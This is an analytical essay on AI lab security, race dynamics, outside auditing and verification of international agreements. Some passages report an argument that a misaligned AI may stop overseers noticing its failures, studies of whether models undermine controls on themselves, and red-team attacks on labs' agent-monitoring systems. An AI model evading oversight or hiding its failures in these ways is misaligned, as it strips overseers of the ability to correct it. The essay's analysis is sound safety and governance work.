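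On the online forum LessWrong, tlevin gives a hypothetical example. Country X has an AI that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, X could use it to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in about eight months. Country Y has a fifth of the computing power. If Y gets the weights, X has to allow for Y building a superintelligence in as little as five months. If Y has to build a similar AI itself first, that takes at least another 12 months, so X has 17 months. X could then spend more than half its computing power on safety, and would have an extra year to negotiate with Y.

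The five months is a worst case. If Y had a fifth of X's computing power, we would expect it to need about 40 months even with the stolen model, so X could pause for more than two years and still win. X rushes because it doesn't know how fast Y can go. Better information about Y's computing power would therefore give X some of the extra time that better security would.

### A bigger prize

Jordan argues in *Hot Take* that each step towards perfect security makes racing more attractive, because fewer people can take what the winner has built. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody would profit from training one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would then arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy because it wanted everyone to have it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to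 build AGI could dominate all the others, so the incentive to invest and race would be enormous. The real world is somewhere between these extremes.

Security also makes losing the race worse. A government that expects to steal the winner's model need not fear going without it for long. If it can't steal the model, it faces a rival with sole use of the most powerful AI in the world. Better security at American labs could therefore make China race harder or try to sabotage those labs, even if Chinese labs' own security stayed the same.

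In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues for tighter security at the labs, warning that without secure weights "we're just building AGI for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). By Jordan's reasoning, an American government that believed this would also have a reason to stop building AGI.

Jordan leaves out misuse and says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly worries about it. But Jordan suggests that bad security might have one advantage even for preventing misuse, because a company that knows criminals will get its model may decide not to create the most dangerous abilities.

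Stealing a model may speed up the race if the model is a tool for winning a bigger prize later, rather than the prize itself, as the racing argument assumes. This happens in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises. Chinese spies steal the best American model, and both governments conclude that leadership in AI might decide who holds power for generations. When the American company's next system shows signs of pursuing its own goals, the company must either shut it down and lose to China or continue and perhaps lose control. A scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way, but it does show how a race could continue despite weak security.

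### Leaks and the incentive to invest

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary industries. In a 1988 model by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, two firms pay for research that lowers their costs and then compete in the same market. The more of each firm's findings leak to the other, the less each firm spends on research. This is a milder form of Jordan's argument, since a leak reduces the reward for research without eliminating it.

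Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal pointed out an opposite effect in 1989. A firm needs its own researchers to understand and use what leaks from others, so leaks can make it spend more on research. The same applies to AI labs, because a rival needs good engineers and large data centres to do much with a stolen frontier model. A rival that hopes to steal one therefore has a reason to invest in both. Security that made theft from the leader impossible would remove that reason.

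These two effects apply to different racers. Better security probably gives the leader more reason to race, since the leader has the most to lose from leaks. It may discourage a follower that planned to copy the leader, unless that follower is a state that fears losing enough to try to catch up on its own.

### A worked example

A simple contest shows how the arguments for time and for racing pull against each other. Two equal rivals choose how much effort to put in, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. D is the difference in value between winning and losing. With probability p, theft wipes out that difference. If one rival puts in effort x and the other y, the first expects to gain:

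(1 − p) × D × x / (x + y) − x

Each rival adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains. Since the rivals are equal, they end up with the same effort, (1 − p)D/4. Suppose also that the winner is six months ahead and keeps that lead only if no theft happens. These numbers are illustrative:

| | Theft likely (p = 0.8) | Theft unlikely (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by each rival | 0.05D | 0.20D |
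| Expected usable lead | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |

Better security multiplies both the effort and the usable lead by four. Whether this makes the world safer depends on three other things: the share s of the extra 3.6 months of lead that the winner spends on safety, the number of months m by which the extra effort brings dangerous AI forward, and the value v of a month at the end of the race relative to an earlier month. Security helps if 3.6 × s × v is greater than m.

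If the winner spends half of the extra lead on safety and all months are equally valuable for safety work, security helps as long as dangerous AI doesn't arrive more than 1.8 months sooner. If the winner spends a tenth, the limit is about 11 days. A month at the end is probably worth more than an earlier one, because researchers can then study the dangerous model itself, or something close to it. If it is worth three times as much, the limit for a winner that spends half of the extra lead rises to 5.4 months.

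The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how large m might be. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the pace of research. By Gan's formula, a lab that raised research's share of its computing power from 12.5% to 50% would get through the period in 18 months instead of about 27. This saves nearly nine months, far more than the 3.6 months of extra lead. If effort quadrupled, security would do harm unless the last few months were unusually valuable and the winner spent nearly all of the extra lead on safety.

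But effort quadruples only if theft destroys the whole value of winning. A lab whose model a foreign government has stolen still has its customers, staff and data centres. Suppose winning also brings a commercial prize worth 3D that theft doesn't affect. Better security then raises each rival's effort by 19%, from 0.80D to 0.95D. That much more research computing power brings the end of the period forward by about one month, according to Gan's formula. The winner can make up for that by using a little over a quarter of the extra lead for safety work.

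Whether security increases or reduces racing therefore depends heavily on how much of the prize a thief can take. It also depends on whether the rivals can increase their effort. If both are already buying every chip they can get, a bigger prize mostly raises chip prices.

### Theft during the race and after it

The best-known model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests that the timing of a theft matters too. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains it, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everything the teams value. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to one another, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's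 victory is as bad as disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, a rival with enmity e expects a payoff of (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. To overtake, the rival has to cut its own safety below s − L. It will do this if s − L is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is greater than L/e. The leader therefore chooses safety of L/e, or 1 if that is lower, because any more would provoke the rival into overtaking.

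With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The original model has no theft in it, but one can add two kinds:

- **During the race.** The rival steals an unfinished model and halves the lead to 0.15. Safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.
- **After the race.** Everyone expects the loser to get a copy of the finished AI, which makes losing half as bad. Enmity falls to 0.3, safety rises to 1 and there is no disaster.

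If theft halves both the lead and the enmity, the two effects cancel and safety stays at 0.5. In this model, security helps by protecting the lead during the race and hurts by making the final result more exclusive.

The same guards and networks prevent both kinds of theft, so a lab can't simply prevent only the kind that is useful to prevent. But it could make losing the race less bad for rivals by promising to share the benefits. The 2021 paper is about one such promise, a windfall clause, in which a company commits to sharing extraordinary profits if it ever makes them. A lab that kept its weights secure and credibly promised to share the benefits would protect its lead without raising the stakes as much. A rival government would need to believe the promise, though, and it might care less about profits than about military power.

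People in real races may be less calculating than these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Once both competitors had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. Security could therefore encourage risk-taking by keeping followers behind, though this matters less if they are so far back that their models aren't yet dangerous. Theft could also encourage risk-taking, since a leader that loses its lead may start to take the same risks.

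### More racers or a less decisive race

Theft can also bring new competitors into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when there are more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

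Gan's model includes both the number of labs and how much a head start matters. Its results describe an imagined scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe with three racing labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, and treats it as the top of a range.

| Scenario | Months to get through the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
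| Two labs race | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs race, with a head start half as decisive | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs follow a common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |

Gan doesn't model theft, but theft could plausibly raise or lower the risk. If a theft gave a third lab everything it needed to compete with two others, the risk would rise from 53% to 75%. If three labs were already racing and each expected to be robbed, a head start would be worth less, and halving its value would lower the risk from 75% to 49%.

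The first possibility seems more likely for a state that has plenty of chips but no frontier model, and the second for established competitors that can steal from each other.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and every lab would bear all the extra danger its research created. Letting everyone steal would not have the same effect, because a thief learns the victim's methods and keeps its own private, so the side with better spies would still get ahead. Gan warns that publication in practice also falls short of the ideal, because it happens late, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals.

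### When strong security arrives

The same disagreement came up in the LessWrong discussion of tlevin's example. One of the site's developers, habryka, replied that the "lack of moats is a strong disincentive to develop technology". A moat here is anything that stops competitors from copying a product. Someone who expects an opponent to catch up almost immediately has less reason to race to build AGI, so better security could bring AGI sooner.

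Another commenter thought the important question was when labs would get extreme security. In the commenter's example, a lab with commercial motives builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, despite the risk of theft. China steals the model. The US government then secures the lab and races to build something much smarter before China does. If the lab had been secure earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

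A good answer to the moat argument is that weak security discourages racing only if people expect it to stay weak. If investors expect the government to step in and tighten security once models become important enough, they have little reason to hold back now. Labs would then have the same incentive to race as under good security, but would still lose their lead to rivals who steal from them in the meantime.

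The longer labs wait to lock down, the more capable the best unsecured model also becomes. Suppose they lock down only after both the United States and China have a model one step short of AGI. Even if both countries would prefer to pause, each may feel it has to continue because the other needs only one more step. If labs had locked down two generations earlier, the rival would have been further from AGI and both sides would have had more time.

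habryka was unconvinced because habryka expected security against states to stay weak. Protecting weights from them would be "an unprecedented achievement in computer security", especially when thousands of people need access. If that is right, the moat never appears, but nor does the time for caution. The other commenter was sceptical of a more hopeful possibility, that labs without good security would have to pause to build it. Such a pause might not happen, and it would be more useful once a lab had a transformative AI to study than before.

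habryka thought another effect was more important than moats: if a country can't steal its rival's model, it can't be sure how good the model is. Suppose two countries are level, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. Each may speed up to protect itself, notice the other doing the same and speed up again. habryka compared this to nuclear weapons, where knowing how many the other side has can calm a race. tlevin answered that counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any, whereas stealing its AI does, and the AI can then help to build a better one.

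*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supports the point about information with a model of two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of what is safe, both face a growing risk of disaster. When that risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low, racing is the only possible outcome. When all three are high, the firms can only end up pacing themselves, and in between either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, so the danger in this model comes from secrecy about capabilities rather than from securing model weights.

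### Why do people invest when security is weak?

Jordan noticed a problem with the racing argument. If theft makes AGI unprofitable and states can steal from any leading lab, hardly anyone should be willing to fund AGI. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building it. Jordan had no explanation and asked readers for one.

Theft may not cost investors much, because a thief can't easily take a company's customers or data centres. Investors may expect to make their money from ordinary products, long before any model is worth a state's full effort to steal. They may not think much about theft, or they may expect security to improve before theft matters.

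On any of these explanations, better security wouldn't attract much more investment. In the first two, theft threatens only a small part of the prize. Investors who don't think about theft won't notice that it has become less likely, and those who expect better security have already factored it in. The size of current investment is therefore fairly good evidence that the racing effect is small for companies, at least at today's levels of security. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a sudden move to security that could stop a state, because nobody has seen one.

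Governments may respond to better security more strongly than companies. A government that builds AI for military advantage cares a lot about having sole use of it, which it would lose if the AI were stolen. In the worked example, D is a much larger part of the prize for a government than for a company. Governments might therefore hesitate to pay for a huge national project that a rival could copy, and become more willing once the labs were secure.

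In practice, governments might well steal and race at the same time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common actions in all of its simulation games. The games can't show what real governments would do, but they give no sign that the players thought racing was pointless because others could steal the results.

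Beliefs about the prize may matter more than security. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who think racing is in a country's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. If security cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, 1 − p doubles, but persuading a government that D is half as large as it thought would offset that.

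### Has a leader ever spent its lead?

The argument that security buys time for caution depends on the leader using its extra months for safety, which AI safety researchers sometimes call spending or burning a lead. The AI Futures Project included this option in AI 2040, published in July 2026. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes Plan C as "burn some of the lead on safety" and Plan D as racing at full speed.

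Labs have sometimes delayed releases. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it worried about misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude to the public. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview in 2026 are a more recent case.

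The labs gave something up by delaying these releases, and Anthropic may have given up a great deal in 2022. But delaying a release is a limited use of a lead, because the lab can keep developing stronger models in the meantime. There is no clear public example of a leading lab that stopped advancing its capabilities for months because it was far enough ahead to do so. The closest is probably Anthropic's 2026 effort to strengthen its defences, but the company did that in response to a threat, not because it felt comfortably ahead.

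This is weak evidence about what a lab would do with a secure lead, since no lab has had one. Leads have mostly been short, and the models have been much less dangerous than any that would justify a long pause. Still, anyone who supports security mainly because it buys time is relying on labs to use that time for caution on a scale nobody has observed.

Gan's model helps explain why a leading lab might not spend its lead on safety. In the model, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. If it spends the whole year on safety, its chance falls to a third. Perfect security doesn't change this, because the rivals catch up through their own work. A lab also bears the whole commercial cost of slowing down but counts only part of the safety benefit, since a catastrophe would hurt its competitors and everyone else too. In Gan's baseline, one more month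 of delay has to reduce the total danger 33 times as much to be worthwhile for a racing lab as it would for all three labs acting together.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the leader does, provided the leader can make a convincing commitment to caution. Gan is less optimistic, because with the baseline numbers a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on its rivals, and even a large one makes them slow down only partly. In September 2026, six large American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan expects the accord won't slow the race, though the audits could still reduce the danger.

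The AI Futures Project itself prefers a different plan, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to forbid a rapid takeoff driven by automated research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that training methods from the leading data centres would be published, and companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. No project would gain an overwhelming lead, so nobody would have to trust the leader to use it well.

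If such a deal isn't available, a lab or government could decide in advance how to use a lead. For example, it could promise that a company more than six months ahead will devote at least three of those months to safety work before training a stronger model. In Gan's scenario, a rule that delayed all three labs by up to 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A leader acting alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would keep training while it paused.

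## Can a hardened lab still be inspected from outside?

A lab that promises to use part of its lead for safety could break that promise unnoticed if nobody from outside can check. But the measures that keep thieves out also hinder inspectors, because they limit how many people and machines have access to a model or to details of how the lab built it. Every external assessor, meaning an auditor, evaluator or regulator from outside the lab's management, adds to that number.

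The added risk matters more as a lab gets more secure. Suppose again that each person who knows an idea has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 200 employees know it, adding six assessors raises the chance of a leak from about 63% to 64%. If the lab has restricted the idea to 20 people, the same six assessors raise it from 9.5% to 12.2%, an increase of more than a quarter. But a lab that restricts ideas this tightly also needs assessors more, because fewer of its own people might notice a mistake.

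### Too few people to catch an error

Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) is about this loss of scrutiny. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company may well build AGI before 2030. Kokotajlo means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.
2. The company will keep it secret for months, because it fears a public backlash, rivals who race harder and enemies who might shut it down.
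3. Only a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials will read their reports and make the decisions. They will hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each one might leak.
4. Some alignment failures lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic.
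5. The most likely result is therefore a misaligned AI that the small group believes is aligned.

Kokotajlo objects to secrecy, not to securing the weights. He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and scientists to be able to study them, without terrorists getting the weights. He suggests that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. Companies would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that they aren't endangering the public. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the AI.

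He used to hold the main objection, that announcing milestones makes rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and thinks China will find out through spying what the American public doesn't know. But that last point holds only if security is weak. If a lab could keep Chinese intelligence out, China would learn something new from its announcements. Rivals needed only months to find the idea behind o1 after OpenAI announced it. Keeping capabilities secret therefore helps a lab little today but would help it more at SL5.

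Access for 10,000 researchers also creates some risk of theft. A rival that took over a few of their accounts could start distilling an unreleased model. Strict usage limits would help a lot. With 100 compromised accounts and 100 prompts a day from each, a rival would need almost eight years to match the 28.8 million exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates. Limits help less against misuse, where a few answers might be enough.

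Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. One commenter on the post doubts that publicity would spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals would keep control. Even if the commenter is right, publicity would let more people look for errors, and they would find more of them.

### What assessors need to see

In 2024 outsiders mostly assessed models by sending prompts and reading the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published that year by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued that this misses too much. An auditor who can only send prompts finds only the failures those prompts trigger and can't see what caused them. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal calculations and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The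 paper also argued that auditors should see how the developer trained and tested the model.

When outsiders get to test a model also matters. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

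The table gives rough judgements of how much each kind of access adds to the risk of theft, assuming the assessors are honest but targeted by spies.

| Access | What it can reveal | Added risk to weights | Added risk to ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | Behaviour that prompts bring out | None beyond a customer's | None beyond a customer's |
| Queries to an unreleased model | Dangerous abilities before release | Low, but a stolen login allows some distillation | Some, since it shows what is possible |
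| Queries with filters off and raw reasoning visible | Hidden knowledge, signs of deception | Low, but distillation gets easier | Some |
| Retraining on the lab's servers | Abilities that safety training suppresses | Low | Low |
| Weights and internal calculations | Why the model behaves as it does | High if a copy leaves the lab, moderate otherwise | Some, including the architecture |
| Training records, code and computing budgets | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and what the lab prioritises | Very low | High |
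| Staff interviews and internal messages | Actual practices, doubts and near misses | Low | High |

Outside inspectors can get much of the most useful evidence without any contact with the weights. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, relied on internal documents, written answers, interviews with key employees and public evidence. A lab could keep its weights in an SL5 enclave and still provide all of these.

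Protecting ideas is a bigger obstacle to outside inspection, because an assessor has to compare what different teams know, and compartments exist to keep teams from knowing each other's work. A spy who recruited an assessor with access to every compartment would learn far more than one who recruited an ordinary researcher.

### Ways to inspect without spreading secrets

The riskiest arrangement is to send the weights to the assessor, because the copy is only as safe as the assessor's own computers. METR (2026) describes precautions that are careful for an organisation of its kind. It gives each unreleased model a codename and lets only the researchers testing the model see its answers. Staff practise deflecting sensitive questions, outside experts advise on security, and METR tests and audits its defences at least once a year. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen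 a key for querying public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A non-profit can't realistically match the guards and shielded buildings of SL5, so its assessors should work at the lab rather than receive a copy of the weights.

If assessors work on the lab's premises with the lab's laptops, its access limits and monitoring also cover them. But the lab can then watch what they look at and learn what their tests contain. Assessors may also depend on the lab's own AI to review records. During an inquiry at OpenAI in 2026, three outside investigators spent six days on the premises and found about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' work, according to Semafor. Many contained millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 27 working years to finish them. On an isolated network,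 the only model able to help might be the one under investigation, so assessors would want to check a sample by hand or bring in a different developer's model.

For its most secret documents, a lab can provide a reading room where assessors may not bring phones and may take out only notes that the lab has checked. This suits a training recipe better than a large dataset.

A lab can also run experiments on the assessor's behalf and return the results. An SL5 enclave would run only tested and signed code, so each experiment would need approval. If approval took two days each time, an assessor with eleven weeks could run about 27 experiments in sequence, fewer than a researcher exploring a model normally tries in a day.

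Vetting assessors as strictly as the lab's most trusted staff are vetted would lower the chance that one is a spy, but it would also leave fewer qualified people to choose from. If a government did the vetting, it would gain some control over who inspects the labs.

Cryptography and special hardware can sometimes let an assessor learn one fact about a model and nothing else. For example, the lab loads its weights onto a secure chip, and the assessor loads a secret set of test questions. The chip runs a program both have agreed on and releases only the score. The assessor never sees the weights, and the lab can't train its model on the questions. But the owner of the building where the chip is kept could tamper with it, and in this case has a reason to.

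A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result, without relying on the chip. For a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself.

These methods can also verify only what someone has thought to check. They could usefully confirm that the lab hasn't replaced the model the assessor tested, but they can't substitute for an interview in which an engineer mentions a problem the assessor had never considered.

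### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) is the most developed plan for outside inspection. It proposes that auditors examine whole companies rather than single models, with deep access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, compute allocation and decision records. The access should depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide, measured in AI Assurance Levels.

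At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The proposal calls this the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. At AAL-3 they take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so a company set on deceiving its auditors might still succeed.

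To protect secrets, the company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI could summarise material too sensitive to show even to those auditors. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers examine their accounts under controlled terms. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the full version would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed.

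The proposal gives less detail on what happens if a company refuses to be audited. It suggests that insurers and government buyers could make audits worthwhile, and recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for this work but also have more experience of it than almost anyone else.

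### Assessors inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

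OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

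Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. A narrow scope protects secrets better, since an assessor who studies one set of tests needn't learn how OpenAI trains its models, but it also lets OpenAI decide in advance what outsiders may inspect.

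These arrangements partly address Kokotajlo's worry, because outsiders are now inside the lab before a model's release. But only a few outsiders are involved. Six assessors would enlarge a group of 30 insiders by only a fifth.

The fullest test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asked how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure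 near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which no outsider working from the public version could have done. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

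### Who decides what the public can read?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the evidence it couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny says this evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

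Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable for information about bottlenecks, since a rival that knew what was holding Anthropic back would know which problems to solve first. But slowing rivals also helps Anthropic commercially, and the public can't tell how much that influenced the redactions. Because the redactions protected ideas, Anthropic would have had the same reason to make them even if its model weights were perfectly secure.

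Only METR was in a position to check Anthropic's reason independently, and it hasn't always had that job. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier risk report and judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. The February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving evidence out of the report altogether.

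METR also depends on the companies it checks. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, is too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold is evidence of its independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority.

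Anthropic used that authority halfway through the assessment to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have given the most direct evidence so far on whether a leading lab devotes its resources to caution. The result could have been a single percentage, which would have told a rival very little about how to build a model, though people would have argued about what counts as safety research.

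Assessors' own confidentiality rules can also keep the public uninformed. METR tells its staff that, outside official communications, they should avoid statements such as "no lab currently has anything close" to a given ability, because these might reveal what METR has seen. It also treats confirming that it lacks access to something as a possible leak. These rules are sensible protection for the labs, but they require the best-informed outsiders to be especially careful about what they say.

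A better system would give the final decision on redactions to someone who doesn't depend on the lab for access. A regulator could read both the full and redacted versions, hear the company's reasons and reject any that are unconvincing. Congress could also demand the full report, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) suggests. Either option would let more people learn the secrets, and a congressional committee might be much worse than METR at keeping them.

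### Testing the lab's security

Assessors can also make a lab safer from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes information security among the four kinds of risk auditors should examine. Anthropic objected to RAND's security ratings because RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems. That objection would not apply to an auditor with access. The auditor could also read the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its list of security controls and tell the public whether they matter.

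In the earlier example, adding six assessors to the 20 people who shared a secret raised the chance of a leak from 9.5% to 12.2%. If the assessors' advice reduced each person's chance of leaking it from 0.5% to just under 0.39%, the total risk would be no higher than before. Many labs could probably improve that much, but a lab with excellent security would have fewer weaknesses for the assessors to find.

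Some testing of this kind has already been done, mainly on the systems that watch for misbehaviour by the labs' own AI agents. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified the fixes.

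## Does lab security help or hinder verification of international agreements?

Lab security makes a country's AI projects harder to watch from outside, but it also makes them safer to show to an inspector. A country that agrees with a rival to limit AI may have to admit inspectors who work for that rival, whereas a company can choose its assessors and dismiss them if they leak. Inspectors who see enough to be sure that nobody is cheating may also see enough to steal a model or plan an attack on a data centre.

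### When inspection makes a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the problem with a model of two states. One of them, the builder, could secretly develop a new weapon. The other, the watcher, offers it concessions for not doing so. In each period, a secret attempt costs the builder k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case the watcher learns of it at once. If the attempt fails, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. Let S be the most that the watcher can offer for keeping the deal. Let G be how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than if the deal collapsed without it. Leaving out a small discount for later periods, the builder keeps the deal if:

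[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the builder's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With illustrative values of S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the watcher has to detect at least 33% of failed attempts to deter cheating if an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 88% if the chance is 20%.

Spies and satellites alone might let the watcher detect enough cheating to deter it. If not, the builder has to allow inspections, which can also reveal how strong its forces are or where to strike them. With enough access, the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections can detect more than 60% of attempts to cheat. A deal is then possible if deterrence requires detecting 33% of attempts, but not if it requires detecting 88%. In general, no deal is possible if deterring cheating requires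 more openness than the builder can safely allow.

In this model, the obstacle to agreement is that inspectors learn about more than cheating. If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the builder could allow more access until cheating had no chance of succeeding.

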